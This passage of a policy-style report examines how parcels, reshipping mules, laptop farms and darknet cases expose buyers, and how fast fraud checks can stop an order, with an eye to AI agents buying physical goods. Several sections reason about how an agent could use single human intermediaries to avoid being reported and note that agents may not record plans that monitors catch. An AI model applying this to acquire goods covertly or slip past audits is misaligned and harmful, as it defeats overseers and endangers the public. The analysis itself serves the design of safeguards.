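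The total therefore depends on three matched people. With two matches it would have been $2.7 billion, and with four it would have been $1.3 billion. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three puts the total between about $0.6 billion and $8.7 billion.

The method also assumes that the victims at both sites were random samples from the same pool. The estimate would be too high if thieves mostly kept to one site, because matches would be rarer, and too low if the same thieves used their stolen cards through both. The researchers counted a match only when two cardholders had identical names and the purchases were less than a month apart, so they may have missed some matches or mistaken different people for the same person. The average loss is based only on the busiest site, which specialised in expensive electronics, so it may overstate losses at sites that mainly shipped clothes.

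As a rough test, $1.8 billion would require about 250 sites the size of the busiest one in the logs. It would require only about 44 the size of the largest operations Hao and colleagues mention, which reportedly handled close to 50,000 packages a year. The estimate is therefore plausible, but it reliably shows only that losses were probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

### Catching the second parcel

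Hao and colleagues wanted carriers to look for suspicious parcels before they left the country. A carrier can see who tracks a parcel online, and a delivery to a Californian that was tracked only from Russia would be odd. It can also see when one account buys labels for many unrelated senders. And it could inspect more of the parcels going to the places where thieves most often send goods. At each of the three sites with usable labels, at least 85% of the labels were for Moscow or the surrounding area.

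The researchers suggested that the retailers who lose most to these schemes could pay for the inspections. Carriers are well placed to do them because each retailer sees only its own orders. But these warning signs come from repeated shipments, and would be much weaker for an agent or anyone else who needed only one item. If the mule forwarded that item to another American address, there would also be no foreign destination to raise suspicion.

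### The SWAT USA Drop leak

A leak in 2023 suggested that the business had changed very little. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that someone had hacked SWAT USA Drop, a service based in Russia, and that one of its owners blamed a rival. The service listed more than 1,200 mules in the United States and had operated under various names and owners for almost a decade.

SWAT's owners kept their accounts in an online spreadsheet that anyone could open. Each routinely made more than $100,000 a month from their reshipping businesses. Their expenses included advertising, stolen postage labels and contractors who tested mules' honesty by sending them fake jewellery. The service got its labels through stolen cards or hijacked carrier accounts, a practice some earlier operators had banned because it exposed mules.

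Krebs contacted one of the mules on the list, a young man in Maryland called Kareem. He had found the job on an online job board and had spent several weeks forwarding iPads and Apple Watches. He expected his salary within days, but Krebs told him he would probably never get it.

Finding the owner was much harder. In a second article, KrebsOnSecurity (2023) used old forum messages and reused passwords to connect him to a man in Russia, who did not respond to requests for comment. The mule was easy to reach because the scheme could not work without his real address, while the owner did not need to reveal where he lived.

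### Employers' laptops in American homes

North Korea uses a similar arrangement to earn wages. Its IT workers pose as US residents to get remote jobs with American companies. The employer mails a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home, where a helper keeps it online so the worker can control it from abroad. Investigators call a home used this way a laptop farm.

The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that a judge sentenced Christina Chapman to 102 months in prison for a scheme that defrauded 309 US companies, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Agents seized over 90 laptops in a search of her home in October 2023. She had also sent 49 laptops and other devices overseas, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The overseas shipments fit the usual pattern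 of reshipping, except that the companies had sent the devices to someone they thought they employed.

Each employer presumably saw one new recruit at one address and had no way of knowing that other companies were sending laptops there too. The carriers delivered all the laptops but had no obvious reason to compare the senders.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Its US manager, Kejia Wang, supervised at least five helpers, who kept hundreds of companies' computers in their homes. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two smaller cases, and its *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* covers a man who sold stolen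 identities to remote IT workers.

| Defendant | Role | Prison sentence | US companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Received and hosted laptops | 102 months | 309 |
| Kejia Wang | Managed other hosts | 108 months | More than 100 |
| Zhenxing Wang | Hosted laptops in the same scheme | 92 months | More than 100 |
| Erick Prince | Supplied workers and hosted laptops | 18 months | More than 64 |
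| Matthew Knoot | Hosted laptops | 18 months | At least 4 |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold identities | 60 months | 40 |

American courts have mostly punished the helpers. Knoot went to prison for work that had paid him $15,100 in the roughly one year before the FBI searched his home. When the Justice Department announced the Wangs' sentences in April 2026, eight other people indicted over their scheme were still at large.

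The newest official figures are from October 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) announced action against schemes affecting more than 70 US companies. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that raids in September targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and recovered 187 laptops and other devices. Authorities had raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states the year before.

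The Texas raids recovered fewer than five devices per home, compared with Chapman's 90 laptops. This fits the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), which describes how the workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that losing one home does less damage. A home with four laptops also attracts less attention than one with 90, but the workers need many more helpers, any of whom could expose the scheme.

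The FBI says recruiters look for Americans under financial stress and offer them simple freelance jobs, often with an invented story about why the employer needs someone in the country. Helpers now also attend interviews, verify identities and take drug tests. Fortune (2026) reports that investigators find it hard to distinguish helpers who know what they are doing from those who don't, because some people who lent their identities later claim that someone stole them.

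Employers usually check a new recruit's identity more thoroughly than retailers check a laptop buyer's. These cases therefore suggest that a willing helper can get a distant person through fairly demanding identity checks, at least when the organisation already wants the deal to go ahead.

### What an AI agent could take over

An AI agent could probably do much of the operator's work. The mules in Hao and colleagues' records communicated with operators only through a website's messaging system, and agents can already hire people for errands through legal task marketplaces. This is an inference, because the reshipping records and the laptop prosecutions all concern schemes run by people.

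The closest evidence involves people using AI tools. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly by several governments, warns that North Korean IT workers may use language models to write convincing profiles and messages. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in job interviews but still needed a laptop farm in the United States.

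Automation would help most with recruitment. A scheme that replaces its whole workforce every 30 days has to answer many applicants, and a language model could do this very cheaply. But the model could not accept a parcel at the door. Each mule who accepts one has a home address and can tell the police what arrived and where it went. Prosecutors can call the mule as a witness and use parcel records to support the testimony.

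As with chip smuggling, a single purchase needs far fewer helpers who might talk than a large reshipping scheme does. If, for illustration, each mule had an independent 1% chance of going to the police, a scheme with 881 mules would almost certainly be reported at least once, while an agent that needed only one mule for a single delivery would have a 99% chance of not being reported.

A mule's evidence may also be of little use to investigators. Kareem knew a website and the name of an employer, but the employer was a front. Investigators would have to work from the payment for the label, the website's records and the forwarding address. An agent could lengthen the route by hiring more mules, but each would be a potential witness and add a chance for the goods to go missing, and somebody would still have to collect them at the end.

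## Court files on parcels as evidence in darknet market cases

Darknet markets remove almost every check that an ordinary online order has to pass. People reach these websites through software such as Tor, which relays traffic through several computers so that a site and its visitors don't learn each other's network addresses. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, without a bank or card issuer. But the goods still travel by post or courier, so court files on these markets show how much a delivery can reveal about people who have hidden nearly everything else.

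The cases below mostly concern people trading illegal drugs, and none involves an AI agent.

### The records a parcel creates

Postal workers and cameras can record the outside of a parcel, which shows an address, postage and often a return address. According to the magazine Reason, investigators looking for a darknet seller called HumboldtFarms asked a California post office in 2017 to watch for large batches of parcels with the same two stamps. A batch arrived a week later. Over several months, the Postal Service recorded the false return addresses and used surveillance footage to see who was dropping the parcels off.

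Tracking scans give investigators a time and place to look for in other records. According to The Cyber Post, investigators used the scan of one undercover purchase to choose which images to examine from the camera on a postal self-service kiosk, then compared those images with driving-licence and jail photographs. Tracking can also expose the person waiting for a parcel. VICE's *An alleged dark web drug dealer got busted by a fake mailman* describes an inquiry that began with a suspicious parcel. Someone had checked its progress online, and the IP address they used led to the home of Bates, the accused dealer.

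Postage sales and customs inspections produce further records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Alleged Darknet Drug Dealer Caught After Offline Mistakes* reports that post office staff became suspicious of a customer, Okparaeke, and noted his driving licence and car registration when he bought stamps in bulk. Officers at JFK airport intercepted fentanyl parcels from abroad addressed to him. Meanwhile, other officers were buying fentanyl from a darknet seller. The drug, packaging, postage and return address matched, linking the two inquiries.

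A parcel's contents can connect it to the place where someone packed it. IRS's *California duo charged with operating nationwide darknet drug trafficking operation* (2026) reports that searches of two homes found warning leaflets identical to those in undercover purchases. Investigators say they linked more than 500 parcels to the pair in seven months of 2025. These are allegations from a July 2026 indictment.

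A parcel's label shows where it was sent but not who ordered it, since anyone can post something to a stranger. Police therefore sometimes make a controlled delivery, letting an intercepted parcel continue to its address and watching who takes it.

### Recording the outside and opening the parcel

US law protects the inside of sealed mail much more strongly than the outside. In *Ex parte Jackson*, decided in the 1870s, the Supreme Court gave a sealed letter in the post the same protection as papers in its owner's home, but did not extend that protection to the letter's outward form and weight.

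A mail cover is a record of what appears on the outside of someone's mail, made without that person's consent. Under the federal regulation *39 CFR Part 233*, a law enforcement agency sends a written request explaining its reasonable grounds to the Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's own police. The Inspection Service, rather than a judge, decides whether to approve the request. An order normally lasts up to 30 days, but the Inspection Service can renew it.

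Investigators generally need a search warrant to open a sealed domestic parcel, and a judge will issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the parcel contains evidence of a crime. Customs officers can open mail from abroad more freely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy Statement to Part 145* lets them open sealed mail that seems to contain more than correspondence if they have "reasonable cause to suspect" it contains merchandise or contraband.

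| Step | What officials generally need |
|---|---|
| Record the outside of domestic mail | A written request that the Postal Inspection Service approves |
| Open sealed domestic mail | A judge's warrant, or the sender's or addressee's consent |
| Open a sealed item from abroad that seems to contain goods | Reasonable cause to suspect merchandise or contraband |
| Read a letter inside it | A judge's warrant, or the sender's or addressee's written consent |

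Some cheaper classes of mail count as unsealed, and a mail cover can record their contents too. The U.S. Postal Service's *Inspection Service Authority* (2016) updated the definitions of sealed and unsealed mail to match its current mail classes. The mail-cover rules don't apply to private couriers such as FedEx. A courier's contract may let its staff open a parcel, but the police generally still need a warrant, consent or a recognised exception.

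### A seller whose parcels attracted attention in 2016

Albie Pagan of Utica, New York, sold opioid pills and counterfeit money on several darknet markets under the name H00k3d. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* (Franklin, 2021) sets out the FBI's evidence against him. The table lists that evidence by date of event and includes the search that followed.

| When | Evidence | What it contributed |
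|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Postal workers noticed 11 suspicious parcels, which held counterfeit money, and reported a customer's number plate | Began an earlier inquiry and pointed to Pagan's car |
| July to September 2016 | Inspectors seized six more parcels and found 55 pills | Added drugs to that inquiry |
| October 2016 to July 2017 | A market's server, which police later seized, recorded H00k3d's withdrawals | Linked the seller to accounts at two cryptocurrency exchanges |
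| January to December 2020 | Investigators made 13 undercover purchases | Showed what H00k3d sold and that similar parcels came from Utica |
| July 2020 to February 2021 | Post office staff described a regular customer for the same kind of stamps | Supported the link to Pagan |
| September and November 2020 | Agents watched Pagan posting parcels | Linked particular orders to him |
| February 2021 | Agents searched his home | Confirmed the link with matching packaging, pills and counterfeit notes |

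The September surveillance connected an online order to Pagan. Agents placed two orders on 15 September and watched him leave home that morning and post envelopes around Utica. Inspectors then found similar envelopes in the collection boxes he had used. Postal records from the next day showed a parcel addressed to the undercover agent.

The inquiry into H00k3d began in January 2020 with the market account, not a parcel. Exchange records separately linked Pagan to the case. Someone had accessed one exchange account in November 2017 through an internet connection registered to him. The other account was in a false name, but the exchange's KYC file identified one of Pagan's relatives. Franklin doesn't say when the agents received those records, so it is unclear whether the parcels or the payments led them to Pagan first.

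The 2016 evidence shows that a recognisable parcel does not always lead to a quick arrest. Postal workers had connected the mailings to Pagan's car before H00k3d joined AlphaBay, a large darknet market, in October 2016. Franklin mentions no charges from that inquiry. Pagan kept selling until 2021, and DEA's *Dark Web Vendor of Opioids and Counterfeit U.S. Currency Pleads Guilty* (2021) puts his sales at more than $1.2 million.

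### A notebook in an Arizona rubbish bin

Parcels played a smaller part in identifying Veronica Dittman. McCoy (2023) alleges in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* that she packed and mailed drug orders for Rick Schiffner, who sold fentanyl and methamphetamine under names such as TrustedTraphouse.

The FBI made its first undercover purchase in February 2022. Postal records showed that the parcel had entered the mail in Peoria, a suburb of Phoenix. This narrowed the search to the Phoenix area but did not identify anyone. The FBI completed six more purchases by the end of May. A blockchain analysis company linked the wallet that received payment for one of them to an exchange account in Schiffner's name, with a Phoenix house as its billing address.

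On 5 May, investigators searched the rubbish from that house and found a notebook with Schiffner's name on it. A page headed "Dec 28 order" listed 16 customers by their market names, with a real name beside each. Postage data for 28 December 2021 included labels for at least 12 of the real names. That many matches on one day are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the postal data confirmed that the notebook recorded real shipments, but the names themselves came from the rubbish search.

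Agents saw Dittman leaving the house in July and arrested Schiffner in August. Schiffner pleaded guilty in December 2022. That month, an informant told agents that Dittman had worked nights at the house filling orders. Dittman also had an account at Schiffner's exchange, with the same credit card attached, and had given the exchange a photograph of herself and her identity document. Recorded calls between Schiffner and a friend in prison included complaints about her work.

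The parcels were strong evidence that somebody in the house was selling drugs, but did little to show that Dittman was involved. To connect her to the sales, the FBI relied on people who knew her and on records she had left elsewhere.

### Buyers who ordered repeatedly

Recent cases against buyers depend much more directly on parcels. *Oregon Man Sentenced to Federal Prison for Attempting to Sell Cocaine* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026) describes four parcels addressed to Dominick Aragon. Investigators intercepted one containing about an ounce of cocaine in February 2025 and another containing two ounces in March. In April, they seized two more that had his name but an acquaintance's address.

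The first parcel is the earliest evidence in the prosecutors' account, though they don't explain why investigators picked it out. Aragon was already under court supervision after a sentence for distributing cocaine, so he was easier to suspect than a buyer with no record. He pleaded guilty to attempting to possess cocaine in order to sell it, and a judge sentenced him to 60 months in January 2026. Interception both provided evidence and kept the cocaine from reaching him, which is unusual among the cases here.

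A controlled delivery in West Virginia led investigators to two people whose names were not on the parcel. According to The Intermountain's *Two sentenced in ‘dark web drug scheme’* (2026), a postal inspector intercepted a package of methamphetamine sent from Los Angeles to Keith Westfall. Investigators let the delivery proceed, watched Westfall take the package in, and later saw Kelly Kalivretenos and Corey Kneeland arrive at his home to collect the drugs. The three received sentences of 60, 57 and 121 months.

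In this case, the parcel linked the order first to a recipient and then to the people receiving it with him. A controlled delivery can similarly lead police from a human intermediary to the principal behind an agent's order, but only if someone collects the goods while police are watching. It would be less useful if the intermediary mailed the goods onward, as reshipping mules do.

Both cases involved buyers who ordered repeatedly. They don't show how often police catch someone who orders once.

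### What sellers and buyers feared

People who used these markets also saw delivery as a weak point. *Delivery dilemmas* (Aldridge and Askew, 2017) uses data from Silk Road, the first major darknet drug market, collected in September 2013, weeks before the FBI closed it. Aldridge and Askew chose six types of drug from nearly 11,000 drug listings and randomly selected 100 listings for each type, with no more than one per seller in each type. They also read the market's discussion forum, whose users included buyers.

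Of the 600 listings, 335 (56%) mentioned shipping, 191 (32%) mentioned data security and 124 (21%) mentioned encrypted communication. On the forum, sellers worried most about posting parcels and buyers about receiving them.

Aldridge and Askew describe these sales as "stretched". A street deal may take moments and involve two people, while a postal sale takes days and the parcel is handled by workers who don't know what they are carrying, any of whom might notice something wrong.

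The 56% figure probably overstates how many sellers were warning customers about the police. It includes 283 listings that described shipping methods and 106 with refund or replacement policies, which any online shop might have. But sellers wrote the listings to attract customers, so some may have left out risks that worried them. The forum posts are better evidence of fear, though people who post about security may be more anxious than those who don't.

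*How and why vendors sell on cryptomarkets* (2020), published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, argues that market data alone can't adequately show how sellers see and manage risk. It also notes that buyers and sellers who trust each other may move their deals off the market, where researchers can't observe them. The study doesn't measure how often police intercepted a parcel or made an arrest.

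### How often parcels give people away

Like the export cases, these court files leave out people who were never caught, so they can't show what share of sellers are caught. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *Chief Postal Inspector Discusses Operation Dark HunTor* (2021) reports 151 arrests across several continents and seizures of $31.5 million in cash and cryptocurrency and about 259 kg of drugs. The IRS's *Four arrested in latest L.A. County-based JCODE operation* (2025) describes a much smaller operation by a US task force on darknet drug sales. Arrest totals don't show how many sellers remained free or how many arrests depended on a parcel.

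The number of parcels that sellers sent before their arrests suggests that most got through. *Conspirators sentenced to prison for using darknet marketplace* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia, covers four men who made at least 9,000 sales of counterfeit pills between May 2022 and June 2025, or about 240 a month, mainly through darknet markets and the post. Prosecutors connect the pills to more than a dozen fatal overdoses, which happened before the arrests. The four men are serving sentences of between 12 years and 18 years and four months.

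Police may not be able to identify a parcel's sender quickly, even when they have the parcel. Xu (2025), in *Drug Kingpin in Queens Sentenced in One of the Largest-Ever Dark Web*, reports on a group that mailed more than 10,000 drug packages under the name FireBunny. Investigators began buying from it in June 2021, and every package they received until March 2022 came from Queens in New York. They arrested its leader, Nan Wu, in July 2022 on an existing federal warrant. A postal employee had been helping the group by checking the status of its packages from overseas, so postal records can also help the people police are trying to find.

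Sellers are more exposed than individual buyers, much as large reshipping schemes are, because every parcel is another chance for someone to notice. Suppose each parcel a person sends or receives has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leading police to them. A seller who posts 9,000 parcels is then almost certain to be found (1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.99%). A buyer who receives 20 has about a 2% chance of being found, and a buyer who receives one has a 0.1% chance. The true rate is unknown, and parcels from one seller are not independent, since they often look alike. But sending thousands of parcels would still be much riskier than receiving one at any plausible rate.

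Someone who buys only once can still appear in a seller's records. After the arrest of a Texas man named Brewer, investigators seized a ledger of 757 drug shipments to 609 addresses over about four months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas (*NDTX Charges Alleged DarkWeb Drug Trafficker Arrested in DOJ Operation DisrupTor*, 2020). There were 148 more shipments than addresses, so at least 461 addresses received exactly one. Those buyers' exposure depended on the seller's bookkeeping as well as their own behaviour. Appearing in a ledger does not mean a buyer will be prosecuted, since police have to decide whether a small purchase is worth pursuing.

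The files also contain only some of the evidence. Franklin and McCoy both state that they included only enough to establish probable cause. An affidavit may therefore omit failed leads, unneeded evidence and methods that investigators prefer to keep secret. Parcels could have mattered to an investigation even if the affidavit barely mentions them.

Someone who used an AI agent to buy one item would be in much the same position as the single buyer. Lawful goods such as a laptop would attract even less attention, because they give an inspector no reason to seek a warrant. Ordinary parcels would therefore probably start investigations less often than drug cases suggest. The cases are a better guide to how investigators could use a parcel afterwards, if they knew which purchase to look for and the relevant records still existed.

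### Objections to mail surveillance

Mail covers raise a privacy objection because the outsides of a few weeks' envelopes can reveal someone's doctor, bank, church and political causes. They also record the names of people who write to a suspect, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The U.S. Postal Service calls the privacy and security of the mail "core values" and bars anyone from recording information from a customer's mail except for postal operations and specified law enforcement purposes. The dispute is largely about how broad the law enforcement exception should be.

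The Postal Service can approve a mail cover without outside review, and its internal approval has not always been careful. In 2014, its inspector general audited a sample of outside agencies' requests and found that 21% had been approved without the proper written authority and 13% lacked adequate justification. In 2023, a bipartisan group of US senators asked the Postal Inspection Service to require a judge's approval before sharing mail cover records, but it declined.

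Defenders of mail covers can reply that a cover reveals less than a search, needs a stated reason and has a time limit. Covers are also most useful early in an inquiry, when investigators may not yet have enough evidence for a warrant. This is a serious argument against requiring probable cause for every cover, but a much weaker one against involving a judge at all, because a court could apply a lower standard. Investigators in the Pagan case obtained warrants to open parcels and a court order to monitor his internet connections, so asking a judge for postal records too would probably not have been a great burden.

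Someone who has parcels sent to another person may not succeed in challenging a search of them in court. Bates had paid a woman named Carlozzi to accept his parcels, and he objected that inspectors had used a dog to sniff them without a warrant. VICE reports that the judge rejected his motion because he had given up control of the parcels to Carlozzi, who had no privacy claim of her own since she was only holding them for him. If other courts follow this reasoning, a principal who has goods delivered to a human intermediary will have less protection against a search.

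## Timing evidence on when a suspicious order can be stopped

A parcel's records mostly help investigators after it has arrived. To keep goods from someone who shouldn't have them, somebody has to suspect the order and act before delivery.

When someone buys a laptop, the payment takes seconds, but the seller still has to review and pack the order, and delivery then takes from a few hours to more than a week. Some checks hold the goods until they are complete. A fraud reviewer can keep an order in a queue, a supplier can phone a regulator before shipping, a bank can ask the cardholder to confirm the payment, and a customs officer can detain a parcel from abroad. Fast delivery doesn't weaken these checks unless the seller cuts them short to meet a promised time.

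Other warnings arrive while the order keeps moving. A cardholder may notice a strange charge, or the company operating an AI agent may find the purchase when it audits its logs. These warnings can prevent a delivery only if they come before the parcel arrives.

### A simple model of discovery

Suppose that each day brings an independent chance *h* that someone discovers what is wrong with an order. The chance that nobody discovers it on a given day is 1 − h, so the chance that nobody does for T days is (1 − h)^T. The chance of discovery within T days is therefore:

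1 − (1 − h)^T

With an illustrative h of 5%, this gives 5% after one day, 23% after five and 40% after ten. For a parcel that arrives six hours after the order, it gives about 1.3%.

The model assumes that somebody is looking for suspicious orders. If nobody is, h is zero, so the chance of discovery is also zero however long delivery takes. GAO's first successful purchase of radioactive material with a forged licence seems to have gone unnoticed for about four months, so slower delivery would probably have made no difference.

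The model also assumes that the chance of discovery each day is independent of what happened before. This fails if every reviewer trusts the same false record, such as a company register that lists a nominee as the owner. Suppose every reviewer believes the false record in half of all improper orders, and each of the other orders has a 10% chance of discovery each day. The average chance on the first day is still 5%, but the total chance of discovery can never exceed 50%.

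| Days until delivery | Every improper order has a 5% daily chance of discovery | Half have a 10% daily chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 30 | 79% | 48% |

Long delays are therefore less useful against a buyer with consistent paperwork than the simple formula suggests. Calling the agency that supposedly issued a licence could achieve more than waiting another month.

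If a cardholder takes D hours to notice a charge and R hours to report it, and the bank, seller and carrier then need S hours to respond, they can stop the delivery only if D + R + S is less than the delivery time.

### How fast merchants review orders

In a manual review, an employee looks at an order and decides whether to ship it. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, a survey of 1,278 people who manage merchants' payments and fraud, found that merchants manually review 21% of online orders on average and decline 18% of those. Human reviewers therefore reject about 4% of all orders and never see about 79%. The share reviewed manually was 25% in 2024 and is falling as merchants move to automated screening.

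The review itself is quick. Ravelin, a fraud-prevention company, cites an industry survey in which reviews averaged 5.6 minutes. The Fraud Practice cites an older survey of North American merchants, in which reviews took 4 minutes at merchants with online sales above $100 million a year and 10 minutes at those with sales below $5 million.

An order can wait for manual review much longer than the review itself takes. Riskified's *How online retailers optimize manual reviews for fraud* gives an average review time of 15 minutes in 2014 but describes orders sitting in the queue for hours or even days. In Brink's (2017) figures for consumer electronics, including laptops, fraud decisions took between 11% and 67% of a 72-hour target for shipping an order, or about 8 to 48 hours. The median was 33%, or about a day. Ravelin and Riskified sell software that reduces manual review, so they have a reason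 to emphasise how much time it takes.

A seller that promises same-day delivery can't take a day to review a suspicious order. It has to decide within minutes, let software decide, or break its promise to that customer. Restaurants have the least time. Forter's *How Manual Reviews Negatively Affect Order Fulfillment* cites a survey in which 34% of Americans expected a hot meal within 30 minutes. A laptop retailer can more easily hold a few orders overnight and deliver the rest the same day.

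According to The Fraud Practice, merchants that tracked the results reported that their reviewers missed fraud in 3% of the orders they checked. Merchants usually learn about fraud when a cardholder disputes a payment, so this figure probably leaves out orders that a willing cardholder paid for, even if the goods later caused harm.

### How fast cardholders notice and report fraud

A cardholder may notice if an agent uses a stolen card or its principal's card without permission. Frew and Enriquez (2026) surveyed about 1,000 US cardholders for *61 Million Americans Faced Credit Card Fraud in the Last Year*. Among fraud victims, 26% discovered the latest fraudulent charge within minutes, 36% within hours and 28% within days. The other 10% took at least one billing cycle.

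The daily chance of discovery isn't constant here. About 62% of victims found the charge within hours. If 62% of the remaining victims had found it each day after that, fewer than 1% would have been unaware after five days. Waiting longer therefore adds less chance of discovery than the model predicts, because most people who watch their accounts closely have already noticed the charge.

Alerts seem to help victims learn of card fraud much sooner. For *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud*, Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 150 US victims, half of whom first noticed the fraud on a statement. Of those who learned of it from a notification, 69.8% knew within an hour, compared with 38.7% of those who found it on a statement. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers suspect that some people in the statement group counted from when they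 opened the statement instead of when the fraud happened.

Some victims also wait before reporting. PYMNTS's *If You Were a Victim of Payment Fraud, Would You Know?* reports an older survey in which 38% of victims discovered the fraud on the day it happened and 43% reported it on the day they discovered it. If the two rates were independent, about one victim in six would have reported the fraud on the day of the purchase.

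All these surveys leave out people who never noticed a fraudulent charge, so they overstate how often cardholders report fraud. They also don't apply to a principal who willingly gives an agent a card, since that person has no fraud to report. Even when victims report a charge, the report may not prompt anyone to ask what the goods were for. In Frew and Enriquez's survey, 96% of victims told their card company, but only 8% told the police.

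### How often sellers and carriers stop a parcel

The cardholder's bank still has to tell the seller. Merchants usually learn of confirmed fraud after three to six weeks, according to Ethoca, a part of Mastercard that sells a faster alert service. Most parcels arrive well before then. Mastercard's *What Is Ethoca Alerts for Merchants?* explains that when a cardholder reports a transaction, a participating bank can send an alert, and the merchant can then stop preparing the order or cancel the shipment. Ethoca says this cuts the wait to days, hours or even minutes.

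Ethoca (2017) says in a brochure that sellers of physical goods can stop fraud in "up to 40% of cases". This is the closest available figure to an interception rate, but it is a company's best case for its own product. It also doesn't separate orders still in the warehouse from parcels already on their way.

Once a parcel has left, the seller has to ask the carrier to bring it back. The US Postal Service (USPS) lets a sender request this for $18.35 plus any extra postage, unless the parcel is already out for delivery. USPS warns that "in many instances" it may not intercept the package. It publishes no success rate, according to ParcelPath's *USPS Tracking Intercept*, so it is unclear how often these requests work. UPS offers a similar service and charges only if it completes the request.

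Same-day delivery leaves very little time to stop a suspicious order. If a buyer orders at noon and the van leaves the warehouse at two, the cardholder, the bank and the seller have two hours to act. Only about a quarter of the victims in Frew and Enriquez's survey noticed the charge within minutes. A five-day delivery gives most victims enough time to notice, but the seller may already have shipped the parcel by then.

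### Recognising an agent's order before delivery

No published study appears to have measured how often anyone detects an AI agent's purchase of physical goods before delivery. The research from 2026 covers simulated tests of payment screening and signs that a visitor is an agent.

The clearest sign that an order comes from an agent is a declared agent signature. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* explains that a website can respond to a verified signature by admitting, challenging, delaying or blocking the agent. A seller could therefore hold agents' orders for certain goods until an employee reviews them. But in Visa's survey, only 19% of merchants had a plan and systems in place to accept agents' payments, so many sellers are probably not ready to use these signatures.

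Agents that don't declare themselves can still leave traces. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle (2026) tested six agents and distinguished all of them from people by their network and browser details, although some got past every anti-bot tool.

Recognising an agent doesn't show that anything is wrong with its order. PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* reports that HUMAN Security found harmless and malicious automation occurred at almost the same rate in 2025. A very fast checkout might come from a shopping assistant or from a criminal's software. PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* notes that an agent logging in for its user looks much like someone taking over the account.

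In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity for Trusted AI-Agent*, Ogunsusi (2026) simulated a system for screening agents' payments. The study added invented agents, with spending limits and permissions, to a set of artificial card transactions. The system either approved each payment, sent it for review or rejected it. It sent for review or rejected 1.03% of legitimate transactions, but automatically approved 34.91% of fraudulent ones.

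The system rejected every simulated purchase outside an agent's permitted scope because it could check the purchases against the agent's permissions. But it approved 27.29% of payments when an attacker had taken over a legitimate agent. An agent whose principal wants the improper goods would be even harder to detect, because its orders would fit its permissions.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested detectors on simulated spending records modelled on small digital payments. The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions (a session is a series of actions by one agent) and did no better than chance on 8 of 20 types of fraud. They flagged 90% of sessions in which an agent exceeded its spending limit, but only 3% of those in which it bought something outside its usual domain. Purchases outside the usual domain matter more for physical harm.

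Their results are more encouraging for operators that audit their agents' logs. The detectors flagged 72% of sessions in which an agent's recorded reasoning showed it planning to evade a control. With only about 30 sessions of each type, the margin of error is 19 percentage points. An operator would also have to read the warning before the parcel arrived, and an agent might not write its plans down.

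Human review is more affordable for physical goods than for the payments in this benchmark. Srivastava and Paul calculate that one review costs 143 times the median payment of $0.007, or about $1. A $1 review would add less than 0.5% to the average order placed through Meta's Muse, which is $219.

The number of false alarms could still be a problem. If a retailer received 100,000 agent orders a day and flagged 1.03% of the honest ones, its staff would spend about 96 hours a day on reviews of 5.6 minutes each. At 6.5%, they would spend about 607 hours, the work of roughly 76 full-time employees.

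### Waiting periods and their cost

A seller or government could create more time for discovery by requiring a wait before dispatch. In the simple model with h at 5%, adding three days to a one-day delivery raises the chance of discovery from 5% to about 19%.

Whether a three-day delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how rare improper orders are. If one order in 100,000 is improper, delaying all 100,000 makes honest buyers wait a total of about 300,000 days and catches an average of 0.14 extra improper orders, or one for every 2.2 million days of waiting. If one order in 1,000 is improper, the delay catches one extra improper order for about every 22,000 days of waiting. A general waiting period for laptops would therefore catch far too few improper orders to justify the wait, but one for a small class of dangerous goods might be reasonable.

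A delay also hurts honest buyers more than dishonest buyers who are willing to wait. Someone planning to cause harm can order early, and an AI agent loses little by waiting. But a hospital with a broken machine may have patients who can't wait, and some medical isotopes lose half their radioactivity within hours.

A better design would hold an order until the seller has checked a specific fact, such as whether a regulator issued the buyer's licence. This would give someone a reason to examine the order, and an honest buyer might wait only as long as a phone call takes. Sellers could spare established customers repeated delays, but those customers' accounts would then become more valuable to anyone who took one over.

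### Equipment that makes goods on site

Some goods don't need to be shipped. For example, a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine can produce a sequence itself, so it waits only for the machine to finish. Carriers then have no parcel to recall and customs has none to detain, and no outside supplier reviews the request unless the machine's software sends it to one.

Intervention is then possible when someone buys the machine or its materials, and when the machine's software accepts or rejects a particular product. Customer screening at the time of sale may happen years before a harmful request, so it can't detect what an AI agent later asks the machine to make. Software that screens each design before production would still work, because it holds the request before anything is made or delivered.
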